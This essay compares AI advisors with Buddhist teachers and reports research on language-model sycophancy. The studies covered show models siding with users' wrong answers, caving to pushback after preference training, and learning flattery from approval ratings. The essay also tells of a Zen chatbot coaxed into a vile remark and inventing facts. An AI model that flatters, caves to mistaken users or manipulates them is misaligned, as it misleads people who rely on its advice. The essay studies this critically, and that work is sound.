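Users' openness to disagreement mattered even more. Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed with 14% of the messages that showed the user was open to other views, and with 34% of those that showed the user was not. Vimalakīrti taught patience to the angry and humility to the proud, but these models agreed most often with the users who were least open to other views. The widow's first friend also held back advice from someone who couldn't take it in, but she planned to return in a week. The test allowed each model only one reply, so it can't distinguish flattery from patience, which would require the model to raise the subject again later.

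Some of the adaptation is crude. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion, and the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. The result barely changed when the user claimed to be a professor rather than a beginner. Opinions phrased as "I believe" swayed the models more than those phrased as "they believe".

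The researchers also examined what one of the models, Llama 3.1, computed as it produced its answer. When the user gave no opinion, the model developed a preference for the correct answer in the later stages of processing. That preference never properly formed when the user did give an opinion, and the model came to favor the user's choice instead. The model could have answered correctly, so its error did not come from a lack of knowledge. It also did not adapt its answer to the listener as a teacher would, since a teacher would correct a professor and a beginner differently.

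### Simulated understanding

The critics' argument also applies to models that talk about wisdom itself. *Can AI Facilitate Genuine Nondualist Understanding?* (Krägeloh and Berryman, 2026) discusses nonduality, the teaching that the mind constructs the division between self and world. Contemplative traditions hold that a person has to recognize this directly and that explanations can only point to it. Krägeloh and Berryman use "simulated understanding" to mean talk that seems deeply informed by nondual insight but comes without the change in experience that the traditions call insight.

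In May 2025 they asked ChatGPT whether it could experience nondual awareness. It wrote a dialogue in which a Zen master tells a language model that it speaks the Dharma, the Buddha's teaching, but does not breathe it. When the master asks for its true nature in one word, the model stays silent, and he calls that "Better than most monks." The exchange is witty and quite convincing as Zen, but ChatGPT wrote both parts, including the master's compliment to the machine.

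Claude wrote a second dialogue, between an AI master and a student who feels trapped in thinking of himself as separate from the world. The master asks who it is that feels trapped, and tells the student to put down his understanding and return to his breath. Krägeloh and Berryman think this captures real features of Zen teaching, such as counter-questions and paradox. But the master also sounds somewhat like a flatterer. He begins his last three replies with "Excellent!", "Of course!" and "Precisely!", praising even the student's confusion. A human Zen teacher might say any of these things, and one sample is weak evidence. Since Claude also invented the student, we can't tell from the dialogue whether it would have judged a real student correctly.

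Krägeloh and Berryman worry that the model speaks without realization. They also worry, regardless of whether the model has realization, that its fluency may satisfy users with an answer and spare them the frustration that Zen uses to break down their ordinary thinking. A student who has worked on an impossible riddle for months could now get a polished solution in seconds.

Training on approval would make the second problem worse if users rate an easy explanation above a reply that leaves them baffled. That seems likely when they rate replies immediately, but the paper doesn't test it and describes its arguments as largely speculative without experiments.

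They also doubt that struggle is always useful. The Buddha tried extreme self-denial, gave it up, and taught a middle path so that others would not have to repeat his ordeal. They suggest that AI could clarify concepts, question a student's assumptions and help between meetings with a human teacher. Buddhaghosa would probably have accepted AI's help in clarifying concepts, since he let unrealized scholars explain texts. Simulated understanding does the most damage when the user or the model's wording presents an explanation as the realization it describes.

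### How much comes from users' approval

Ratings reflect how good an answer is as well as what users like. People usually prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and many would want to hear about the doubtful buyer. But approval becomes an unreliable guide when developers optimize for it too hard. Lambert describes a common pattern in which the model's real quality improves along with its reward at first, then gets worse as training keeps pushing the reward up.

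Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined three public collections of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though ties were the most common result. Much of this preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

But some came from cases where the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals and relationships, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries to study differences in values. So what users reward depends a good deal on which people developers ask and what they ask them to judge.

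A more serious difficulty is that models can become sycophantic before preference training starts. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. Once a model had been trained on example answers, it already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Two of the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, OPT and Pythia, had no preference training.

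Users' approval may still be partly responsible. Larger models wrote many of the example answers, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those models had already been through preference training. Raters' preference for agreement could shape a large model's answers, and a small model could then learn it from those answers in its initial training.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how a trait can pass between models in this way. The researchers asked the open model OLMo 3 factual questions, told it that its correct answers were wrong, and counted how often it gave in. It did so 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after. The training data contained no example of a model giving in like this. In about half of the data, the preferred reply always came from a large model and the rejected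 one from a small model, and the large model gave in 22.5 times as often. Training on that half with the preferred and rejected labels swapped lowered OLMo 3's rate to 0.6%. OLMo 3 had evidently picked up the large model's habit from replies about other things, without any user approving of the habit in the data.

Yang's group found a much smaller rise in the same model, 3.3 points, on a similar test with different questions and pushback. Both groups found that preference training made another open model, Tülu 3, slightly less likely to give in this way. How much sycophancy preference training adds clearly depends on the data and the test, so giving a single figure for it would be overconfident.

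The critics are therefore right that if developers train a model on approval, it will drift toward what users like. How far it drifts depends on the ratings, β and the starting model. But developers also train on other things, some of which may indirectly reflect what users like.

An AI judge that scores replies by a written standard can penalize flattery even if users enjoy it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against 20 pairs of standards. One standard in each pair promoted a value such as supportiveness or empathy, and the other promoted its opposite. The model wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases under the standards that promoted these values, 36.9% under their opposites, and 37.9% under a neutral judge. The researchers chose these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions.

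So the wording of a standard can reduce or increase flattery, though the effects in this experiment were modest. Claude wrote the standards from a description of each value, and its instructions did not mention sycophancy. The standard for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A model trained on that standard could learn to behave like the widow's second friend even if no one had asked users what they liked.

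## The case that a model could know enough of the listener's good

If a badly worded standard can teach a model to flatter people, a better one might teach it to help them. Optimists about AI advisors defend this hope in two ways. Some think a model can know enough about people's good to serve it, because developers can give it something like insight or find a substitute for it. Others think a model doesn't need this knowledge, because it passes on what wise people have written and the reader supplies the understanding.

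### Four principles for a wise model

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, propose the most ambitious way of giving a model insight. (They later retitled the paper *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*.) They expect rules that people impose from outside to fail as AI systems become more capable, so they want good conduct to follow from the way a model represents the world. They take four principles from Buddhism:

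- Mindfulness: the model keeps watching its own processing and notices when a narrow goal has taken over.
- Emptiness: it treats its beliefs, goals and concepts as provisional.
- Non-duality: it does not represent itself as fundamentally separate from others, so it has less reason to pursue its goals at their expense.
- Boundless care: it tries to reduce the suffering of all beings, without favorites.

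They also warn against separating wisdom from compassion. "Cold wisdom" grasps emptiness as an idea but doesn't act on it for anyone's benefit. "Dumb compassion" wants to help but misunderstands why people suffer, or becomes attached to being the helper. These resemble Vimalakīrti's two kinds of bondage. Insight is not sufficient on this account either, so they add boundless care because emptiness and non-duality might not make a system benevolent by themselves.

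Emptiness is the easiest of the four to make precise. Laukkonen and colleagues work with active inference, a theory in which a system constantly predicts what it will observe and revises its picture of the world when it is wrong. They add a number, α, that sets how firmly the system holds its earlier beliefs. Minimizing the quantity they propose gives

$$q(s) \propto p(o \mid s)\; p(s)^{\alpha},$$

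where p(s) is how likely the system thought a state of the world was beforehand, p(o | s) is how likely its new observation would be in that state, and q(s) is what it believes afterward. Lowering α makes it hold its earlier beliefs more lightly.

Suppose a model has good grounds for estimating that the widow's buyer is nine times as likely to be a swindler as to be honest. She says he is a lovely man, which the model rates as three times as likely if he is honest. With α at 1, the odds are still three to one that he is a swindler. With α at 0.5 they are even, and with α at 0 they are three to one that he is honest. Holding beliefs lightly can therefore mean believing whoever spoke last, which is very close to sycophancy.

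A defender could reply that the widow's story about the buyer is just as empty as the model's, and that mindfulness should let the model notice when her hopes take over the reasoning. That seems to me the right reading of the proposal, but the model then has to judge how far to trust her, and α doesn't supply that judgment.

Care has a similar problem. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest, among other things, that the model give great weight to other people's signals of distress, but the widow's distress drops as soon as the model agrees with her. They recognize that some suffering is necessary, as when parents raise a child, and they want care to operate over long periods as well as short ones, but somebody still has to decide which of the widow's troubles are necessary.

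The paper acknowledges that people can misuse contemplative insight, citing the sinister "guru". It argues that a machine could be different because developers could build the insight into its model of the world, with no need to enforce it. If they managed this, it would be a real advantage, because a guru can teach emptiness and then forget it when an admiring student visits, whereas such a machine would understand the student in terms of emptiness too.

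But the guru's students also thought that insight was part of him. To know whether developers had succeeded, we would need tests that distinguish built-in insight from fluent talk about it, and the paper leaves those tests to future work. Of its three routes to a wise model, one requires new architectures. Another gives the model a written "wisdom charter", which the paper concedes a model might follow only superficially. The third rewards contemplative steps in the model's written reasoning, and the obvious risk is that the model only learns to write more about letting go of attachment.

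### What the contemplative prompts changed

Laukkonen and colleagues ran a much simpler experiment, which altered only the prompt. They took 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests on subjects such as self-harm, hate speech and defamation, and sent each to OpenAI's GPT-4o in seven forms. One form was the bare request. Four each added instructions based on a single principle, and another combined all four principles. In the last form, "prior relaxation", the model first wrote notes on its possible biases and the harm its answer could do, then answered with those notes in its context. GPT-4o also scored every reply from 0 to 100.

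| Prompt | Mean score | Gain over bare request | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 59.4 | – | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 | 0.33 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 | 0.58 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 | 0.62 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 | 0.72 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 | 0.77 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 | 0.96 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The paper reports d only for the combined prompt, and the other values were calculated from its averages and standard deviations. Every gain except the one for emptiness was statistically significant.

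The emptiness prompt helped least, even though Mahāyāna Buddhists identify emptiness with wisdom. This may be because of its wording, which told the model to treat its directives as guidelines that depend on context. That is an odd way to prepare a model for a test of whether it will refuse. The prior-relaxation prompt, which is mostly ordinary self-examination, did almost as well as mindfulness, so stopping to think may explain a good part of the gains. The researchers did not try an equally long prompt that simply asked the model to be careful and kind, so their results don't show how much the Buddhist content added.

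The scoring also favored the contemplative prompts. Depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance made up 40% of the score, so a rise of 38 points on these three criteria would produce the combined prompt's whole gain even if the replies were no less harmful. The combined prompt also told the model to be compassionate and honest about uncertainty, both of which the judge was scoring.

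The printed examples suggest that the improvement was partly in tone and partly in substance. When a student asked for help with cheating, GPT-4o refused with or without the added instructions, but with them it was warmer and suggested how to use the remaining hours. When another user asked how to attack someone's moral character, GPT-4o gave advice on doing so under the bare prompt but urged dialogue under the combined prompt.

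In a third example, a man wants psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend from leaving him. Given only the request, GPT-4o refused, called manipulation harmful and suggested honest conversation and counseling. Laukkonen and colleagues find this solid but somewhat clinical, and prefer the contemplative reply, which told the man that relationships are impermanent and that people are not truly separate from one another. I am less sure, because a man who cannot accept that his girlfriend may leave could take the remark about separateness as encouragement. The reply guarded against this by also telling him to respect her freedom, but nothing in his question suggests that he was ready for a lesson in non-duality.

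A later version of the paper added the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *contemplative agent rules*, a software project that tries to repeat this test, reports that the paper's effect sizes were above 7. In the project's rerun, a small open model, Qwen 3.5, played ten rounds against an opponent that always defected. Qwen cooperated in 5% of rounds normally and in 95% with the paper's contemplative instructions.

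The effect size for that comparison is 12.7, but the project played only two games under each condition. Two ten-round games that differ by a single round have a spread of about 7 percentage points, and dividing a 90-point change by such a small spread gives a huge effect size. The change in behavior is still large, but it may not be wise. Continuing to cooperate with someone who never does looks more like dumb compassion than adapting to that person.

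A prompting experiment can show that the model already had a gentler or more careful way of answering and that a few paragraphs of instructions were enough to bring it out. It can't show that the model sees people differently, since an instruction to write like a pirate also changes the answers. Laukkonen and colleagues call their prompting "extrinsic" and hope to move beyond it. They also argue that a working equivalent of insight could be useful even if the model experiences nothing, and for the widow that is surely right. She needs a warning about the buyer, whether or not the model has realized emptiness. But the model has to behave reliably, and the benchmark scored only one reply to each request, so it could not show whether the model would keep warning the widow after she had objected for the third time.

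### Ratings from people who know how it turned out

Perhaps a model can do without insight if developers improve the ratings it learns from. The RLHS study of shopping advice tested hindsight simulation, a remedy for ratings that people give too early. The researchers simulated what would follow from the advice and collected the rating only after the rater had seen that outcome. Real people who later used the resulting model met their goals more often and were more satisfied than users of a model trained on immediate ratings.

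The idea of the listener's good here is the listener's own, at a later date. The earlier example of the widow who likes agreement shows how much that could help. She rates agreement 0.7 and a warning 0.5, although agreement does 0.2 units of good and the warning 0.6. Suppose that, once she has seen the consequences, a share h of her rating reflects the good that the reply did and the rest still reflects her taste. The warning's rating minus the agreement's is then

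$$0.6h - 0.2.$$

Training makes warnings more likely as soon as h exceeds one third, so raters don't have to become wise, or even mostly fair, for this method to help. With the same β of 0.1 and even starting odds, the trained model warns her 12% of the time if hindsight has no effect on her rating, 73% if h is one half, and 98% if she rates purely by results.

Simulated hindsight works best for products whose faults appear within a week. The widow may not know for years whether she should have kept the house, and she can learn about the buyer from a simulated future only if the simulator includes him. Her supposed hindsight would also include the simulator's assumptions about what happens to people who sell their houses.

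Advice can also change the person who later judges it. Someone who gave up her friends on a teacher's advice may later be grateful for it because she has only the teacher's admirers left to talk to. People can also approve of a deception in hindsight. Kisā Gotamī would probably have called the mustard seed errand cruel when she was halfway around the village, and she might have been thankful for it by evening, but neither reaction would show whether the Buddha had respected her judgment.

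### Standards and second thoughts

Developers can also write down what good advice is. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should consider people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes. The constitution discourages flattery and accepts reliance on Claude only where the person would endorse it on reflection. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, the assistant is meant to help users, not flatter them. It may acknowledge why someone holds a view, but the facts in its answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question.

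The Model Spec's rule about facts would distinguish between the widow's two friends. It allows a model to speak gently about the buyer to a grieving widow and bluntly to her lawyer, as long as it tells both of them about the swindling.

A standard has an effect only if training makes the model follow it. Laukkonen and colleagues describe two methods. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model uses written principles to criticize and revise its own drafts. In deliberative alignment, from OpenAI, a model learns to consult the rules as it reasons, before it replies. They consider both methods promising but warn that a model can reason its way to whatever answer its motives favor. People do this too, and Buddhists would call it ignorance.

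The company that decides what counts as good in these documents also earns money when people keep using the product. The test of what someone would endorse on reflection gives the user part of that decision, but nobody can observe what the widow would endorse, so the model has to guess. Still, anyone can read a published standard and object to a sentence in it, which a student can't do with a guru's private sense of what is good for her. A model that follows such a standard somewhat resembles Buddhaghosa's conscientious teacher, except that the people who wrote it don't claim to have reached the end of the path.

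In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, Samuel Johnson and colleagues instead treat wisdom as what people use on problems too uncertain or ambiguous to solve by calculation. They emphasize metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. A wise machine in their sense would recognize the limits of its knowledge, consider several people's viewpoints, and choose a way of thinking that suits the situation. With the widow, it would recognize that it knows a lot about bereavement but almost nothing about her, and it would ask her questions.

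There is some evidence that models have the basic abilities metacognition requires. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research by Binder and colleagues, who found that language models can predict their own choices better than an outside observer can. Such a model might be able to work out what it would have told the widow if she had sounded less sure of herself, and notice when that differs from its actual answer for no good reason. But metacognition doesn't include knowledge of what is good for the listener. A con man also needs to know what he doesn't know about his victim, so metacognition makes an advisor more effective whether or not its aims are decent.

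Critics can fairly say that each of these methods takes its idea of the good from someone else, whether a rater, a company or a religion, and that the model never sees for itself what would be good for this particular widow. The best reply is that most human advisors are in the same position. A doctor or an aunt gets her ideas about a good life from other people, and Cheung's ordinary helpers do well enough if they ask before they act. On that view, a model can start without knowing what is good for the widow, as long as it has roughly sound ideas, finds out the facts and leaves her able to disagree. How well current models do this when a user would rather hear something else is a factual question that the contemplative experiment doesn't answer.

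### When the reader supplies the understanding

The arguments so far depend on the model knowing something about the listener. A very different defense of AI in religion makes the reader responsible for the insight, and *The Xeno Sutra* is the most developed example. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, conducted the conversation that produced the text, and his co-authors include Robert Thurman, the translator of the *Vimalakīrti Sūtra*.

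In April 2025 Shanahan talked with ChatGPT o3 about consciousness and invited it to play an AI that meets Maitreya, the future Buddha. He then asked it to recite a scripture so strange and beautiful that no living person could fully grasp it. He had it produce four versions and picked the one with the most striking images and apparent depth. One of its twelve verses reads, "What writes the writer who writes these lines?"

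The three authors read the poem closely. They find in it the emptiness of all things, the collapse of the boundary between subject and object, and a coded description of how engineers train a language model. They conclude that a reader can find meaning and value in the text, but they expressly make no claim about where these come from. They think a text like this gains more value the deeper the commentary it prompts, and they recommend working patiently on one good example instead of reading many poor ones.

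This is a sensible way to read, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. The paper's internet search for 27 unusual phrases from the poem found no match for 21 of them, so the model was evidently composing rather than repeating existing text. The argument that Buddhaghosa's unrealized teacher is safe because he adds nothing of his own therefore doesn't apply to the model. Any protection for readers of the *Xeno Sutra* has to come from the readers themselves, and these readers had decades of experience with Buddhist philosophy.

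The choice among four versions also matters. Shanahan could tell a promising text from a hollow one. Someone without his background who regenerates a scripture until it feels profound selects for their own taste, just as a reward model selects for the raters' taste. A lonely person, for example, might stop at the version that says they have a mission.

The paper compares AI used in this way to a powerful mind-altering drug. It warns that if a user wants to believe that a godlike being has chosen them to carry its message, the model may well find a way to convince them. It advises regular reality checks with family, friends and human teachers, especially for vulnerable people. This advice is a concession that the reader's own understanding isn't always enough.

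### Roshibot and the sincere student

Jiryu Mark Rutschman-Byler, a Zen priest and co-abbot of San Francisco Zen Center, tried something closer to passing on a tradition. *Can a Chatbot Share True Dharma?* (Rutschman-Byler, 2023) describes how he built a chatbot on character.ai to imitate Shunryu Suzuki, the center's founder, whose lecture transcripts he had spent years editing. He gave it some of the transcripts, then rated its replies by how much they sounded like Suzuki. This was preference training with a single, unusually well-qualified rater, and he saw considerable improvement within days.

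Then a member of his community who worked in computational linguistics coaxed the bot into a vile remark on a subject unrelated to Buddhism. Others complained about falsehoods and dull answers. Rutschman-Byler had worried that the bot might mislead someone about the finer points of doctrine, but he hadn't considered that a user with hateful views might hear them confirmed under a revered teacher's name and face. He took the bot offline, consulted his community, and brought it back as plain "Roshibot", with no portrait and with a page of warnings that users must accept first.

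His ratings had taught Roshibot a style, but the model was still built on text from the rest of the internet. It continued to invent facts, such as a visit by a monk who died in 1910 to the San Francisco Zen Center, which was founded in 1962.

Even so, Rutschman-Byler thinks he met real teaching in the AI's answers. He once asked it how to get chewing gum out of upholstery, and it suggested dish soap, alcohol, a fork and ice. When he said he wanted a Zen answer, it told him to leave the gum there and see whether he could have no opinion about it. The answer struck him and reminded him of a story about Suzuki nudging a picture crooked after a student had straightened it. He credits his own sincerity rather than the AI, and says that even with a human teacher, the student's sincere question is what makes the teaching work.

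Only a stained seat was at stake in the gum story, and he had asked for a Zen answer and received one. If the widow asks for a Zen answer about her house and gets the same reply, she may practice having no opinion while the swindler prepares the contract. Rutschman-Byler could hear the remark as a teaching because he already knew what Suzuki taught and could reject replies that didn't fit it. This argument depends on listeners already having that understanding, but people who come to a teacher in confusion are still looking for it.

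Rutschman-Byler has a serious answer to that. Human teachers also depend on their listeners. Before a Zen talk, the listeners vow to taste the truth of the Buddha's words, and a newly appointed practice leader asks them to wash out their ears if anything he said has misled them. Rutschman-Byler knows that he has prejudices he can't see, and he relies on his listeners to find the teaching in spite of him. But a human teacher who sees a student drifting can call her in the next morning, whereas Roshibot left her to notice the drift herself.

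### A tool or a friend

How much the reader must supply depends partly on what the machine is for. Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, distinguishes AI as a skillful means (*upāya*) from AI as a *kalyāṇamitra*, a "virtuous friend" who guides someone toward awakening. Her main example is Xian'er, a robot monk in China. Its makers developed it as a skillful means to bring more visitors to a temple and help Buddhism reach the modern world. Through talking and even practicing with it, some young practitioners have since come to treat it as something of a spiritual friend.

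If Xian'er is a device, the temple is using it, and visitors can ask whether the monks chose well. The robot needs no more insight than the mustard seed did. A friend must meet a much higher standard, because a friend is supposed to notice when the conversation is doing harm. A machine can go from device to friend without anyone deciding that it is ready, simply because people keep coming back to talk to it. The argument that the reader does the understanding is strongest when a competent teacher is using the tool, and it weakens as the tool replaces the teacher.

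Travagnin gives two reasons someone might accept a machine as a friend. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori holds that Buddha-nature, the potential for awakening, pervades everything, including machines. By that reasoning, Xian'er would be no more qualified than any other object. The scholar Robert Geraci argues that "spiritual robots" could replace humans effectively to the extent that people imagine them as purified of humanness.

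Geraci's idea suggests a bolder claim, that a machine free of craving might be a better advisor than a human being. Vimalakīrti blames means without wisdom on passions, attachments and resentments, and most of what goes wrong between a guru and his followers does seem to depend on the guru wanting something. A chatbot doesn't need an income, fall in love with its students, or resent the widow for taking her brother's advice.

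Training on approval can still produce a flatterer's behavior with no craving behind it, and the company that runs the chatbot does need to make money. Nor is it clear that models are free of everything on Vimalakīrti's list. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that language models develop coherent and often rigid preferences as they grow, which is uncomfortably close to dogmatic conviction. A person who has overcome a craving also knows the excuses people make for it. A teacher who once drank can quickly recognize a student's excuse because he used to make it himself, though a model that has read thousands of such confessions may recognize it too.

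A defender of the machine can make the more modest and more useful claim that developers can test its advice. They can put the widow's question to a model a thousand times, changing the buyer's record, her tone or her opinion of him, and see which of these alters the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did much the same with their user profiles. Nobody can rerun a conversation with a lama to see whether he would have praised a poorer student for the same remark. Testing can find faults in a model's advice, and retraining can reduce them, without settling whether the model wants anything. Testing is most reliable where the testers already know the right answer, as they do about a swindler. They would find it harder to agree on what to tell a widow who simply can't bear the rooms and whose buyer is honest.

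## What makes fitting words to a listener manipulative

Teachers and developers who worry about manipulating their listeners usually try to learn more about them. The philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams thought that someone who learned enough could not avoid manipulating them. If he is right, a buddha who knows everything about the widow is less able to advise her without manipulating her than a friend who has to guess.

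### Knowing how someone will respond

Amod Lele, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy, reproduces the argument from Adams's book *The Virtue of Faith* in "omniscience and manipulation", a 2009 post on the blog Love of All Wisdom. Adams imagines knowing exactly how other people would respond to anything he might do. If he pursued his own ends, he would be working people as he works a typewriter, where each key gives a known result. If he deferred to what someone else wanted, he would be making that person's end his own and working them to achieve it. He could escape this only by forgetting or ignoring what he knew. Adams thinks an attitude of control follows from the very idea of acting on people whose responses one knows, even if one is neither selfish nor immoral.

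Suppose an advisor knows that the widow will cancel the sale if she hears about the buyer's record and will go ahead if she doesn't. The advisor can't leave the decision to her by saying nothing, because silence determines the outcome as much as telling her would. A friend who has no idea how the widow will react can say what she thinks and wait for the widow to decide.

Predicting a response seems too little for manipulation, though Adams has a good point about silence. Anyone who shows a good bookkeeper a wrong total can predict that she will correct it, because she reasons well. Lele cites a contrast from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*. MacIntyre writes that treating people as ends means offering them what one takes to be good reasons and leaving them to evaluate those reasons, while treating them as means is using whatever will work on the occasion. An advisor who mentions the buyer's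 record because it is a good reason not to sell respects the widow's judgment, even if the advisor is sure of the result, but an advisor who would have been just as willing to invent the record doesn't respect it.

Adams's argument also concerns knowledge of how a listener will respond. Such foresight is closer to reading minds than to *prajñā*, the understanding of emptiness, and Atiśa credits mind reading to concentration. A teacher could have deep insight into emptiness and still not know what a student will do next. The argument applies to buddhas because most Buddhists believe that buddhas know everything.

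### The bodhisattva who does what Adams fears

Lele was struck by how alien Adams's worry is to Śāntideva, an Indian Mahāyāna thinker. Śāntideva's bodhisattva does best when he knows other people's motives, because he can then help them out of suffering. Adams sees a trap in adopting another person's end and manipulating them to serve it, but for Śāntideva this is the highest thing a bodhisattva can do. Andrew Moon, a philosopher of religion, made a similar objection to Adams from a Christian point of view. He argued that God knows people completely and "manipulates" them in Adams's sense, and that there is nothing wrong with this. But Śāntideva also wants human beings to become omniscient helpers themselves.

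Lele (2013), in *The Compassionate Gift of Vice*, discusses Śāntideva's advice to give people alcohol, weapons and sex. According to the Indian Philosophy Blog, Śāntideva recommends giving alcohol to alcoholics to help them become mindful, although he also says that drinking hinders mindfulness. The drinker accepts the gift because he wants a drink, whatever good it does him later. By MacIntyre's contrast, the bodhisattva is using whatever influence works rather than offering reasons.

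Lele also noticed how little Śāntideva says about honesty. He wonders whether the doctrine of emptiness explains this, since truth might matter less to someone who thinks there is no absolute truth. The *Hevajra Tantra* counts against that explanation, because it teaches emptiness and also forbids deceiving beings.

Some readers of the post defended the Buddhists. One asked whether an omniscient being could use others as objects of desire, and suggested that if it couldn't, Adams had nothing to worry about. This reply assumes that control means making people serve one's own ends, and that a bodhisattva who has seen through the self has no ends of her own. Lele answered that Adams's argument didn't depend on selfishness, because the bodhisattva is still using people even if she does it for their ends rather than hers.

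The philosopher Massimo Renzo's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports Lele's answer. Renzo argues that someone who manipulates a friend into reaching a goal the friend already has still imposes an end, namely that the friend should reach it. The friend is no longer free to decide whether and how to pursue the goal. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarizes a paper in which Jonathan Parry makes the related claim that competent people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property.

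The Buddhist reply answers the charge of exploitation but not the charge of control, since a person without selfish goals can still have goals for other people. When Kisā Gotamī asked for medicine, the Buddha sent her on an errand meant to make her accept her son's death, a goal he had for her before she had it herself.

Another reader compared the bodhisattva to a magnet under a sheet of iron filings, and asked whether the filings line up because of the magnet or because of their own nature. Lele took this to mean that people in a sense choose the skillful means they receive, and the reader agreed. Like Hamlin's appeal to karma, this idea would excuse any teacher, no matter what happened to the students.

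### Four tests for manipulation

Most philosophers who write about manipulation want a narrower definition than Adams's, one that excludes respectful ways of influencing people. The main accounts give four tests for whether influence is manipulative.

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond subliminal advertising and hypnosis, at least as films portray them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a more useful version, on which an influence is manipulative if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. But people also manipulate one another openly. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes lazy Dan, who gets John to do a math problem by saying he is sure John can solve it in no time. John knows that his pride in his ability is a weak spot, and the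 flattery works anyway. Warning users that a chatbot flatters people might therefore not make the flattery any less effective.

On the trickery account, to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant standards. Lying counts, and so does making someone feel guilty over nothing. Robert Noggle's well-known 1996 version uses the standards that the influencer accepts. Others prefer objective standards, under which someone who sincerely spreads a foolish fear could count as manipulative.

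The pressure account covers cases without trickery. On this account, an influence is manipulative if it penalizes refusal but stops short of coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. Most philosophers who discuss pressure think it is only one form of manipulation.

Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the manipulators in all these cases don't care whether their method reveals reasons to the listener. On his account, an influence is manipulative if the person exerting it would have used the same method even if it had not revealed reasons to the listener. A method reveals reasons if it makes the listener more likely to do what she has reason to do because she recognizes the reason. A picture or a show of emotion can do that, just as an argument can. Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters, who don't care whether what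 they say is true.

Under Klenk's test, a politician is manipulative if he gives voters excellent arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about their votes. A marketer who puts up a poster about a medicine's real benefits is not manipulative, even if she doesn't care about every passer-by's goals. An advisor therefore doesn't have to love the listener to avoid being manipulative. Klenk also accepts that lovers and parents of young children often manipulate one another harmlessly, so on his account manipulation is not always wrong.

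Klenk adds a second condition, that the method must in fact reveal reasons, and he counts a breach of either condition as manipulation. Read literally, this would make an honest teacher manipulative if their careful explanation only confused the student. That is hard to reconcile with his description of manipulation as a lack of care, so the comparison below uses only his main condition.

### The tests applied to four advisors

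To compare the tests, it helps to fix what each advisor does:

- A realized teacher, the Buddha, sends Kisā Gotamī to find a mustard seed from a house without a death.
- A conscientious unrealized teacher explains to the man who has quarreled with his brother why the tradition recommends loving-kindness for anger, and lets him choose another practice.
- A self-serving teacher wants a bigger temple. He tells a rich student that her reluctance to pay for it is attachment, that his harshness is skillful means, and that he can't teach someone so closed.
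- A model trained on approval tells the widow that selling is brave and right, because replies like that have scored well.

| Manipulative if … | Realized teacher | Conscientious teacher | Self-serving teacher | Model trained on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the advisor knows exactly how the listener will respond (Adams) | Yes | No, he has to ask | Only as far as he can predict her | No, it can only estimate |
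| the influence is hidden | Yes, she doesn't know what the errand is for | No | Yes, if he hides what he wants | Depends on what has to be hidden |
| the advisor tries to induce a faulty belief or emotion | Yes, she believes the errand can succeed | No | Yes, unless he believes it himself | Unclear by its own standards; by objective ones, yes when the reply misleads |
| refusal is costly | No | No | Yes, she may lose her teacher | Usually not |
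| the advisor doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons (Klenk) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if approval alone selected the reply |

The tests give the most conflicting results for the Buddha. Those for hidden influence and trickery depend on what Kisā Gotamī knows when she sets out, and at that point she has a false belief and does not know his plan. Klenk's test depends on why the Buddha chose this errand. It reveals the reason he wants her to grasp, because every household she visits has lost someone. On the usual reading of the story, he would not have settled for a potion that simply dulled her grief, even though it would have been quicker. Readers have to rely on the story for his motive, as they rely on the *Vimalakīrti Sūtra* for its hero's.

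A defender of the Buddha could also accept that he manipulated her but say that it was justified. Many philosophers hold that manipulation always counts against an act but that something else can outweigh it. On that view, it would still have been better to bring her to the same understanding without a falsehood, if that was possible.

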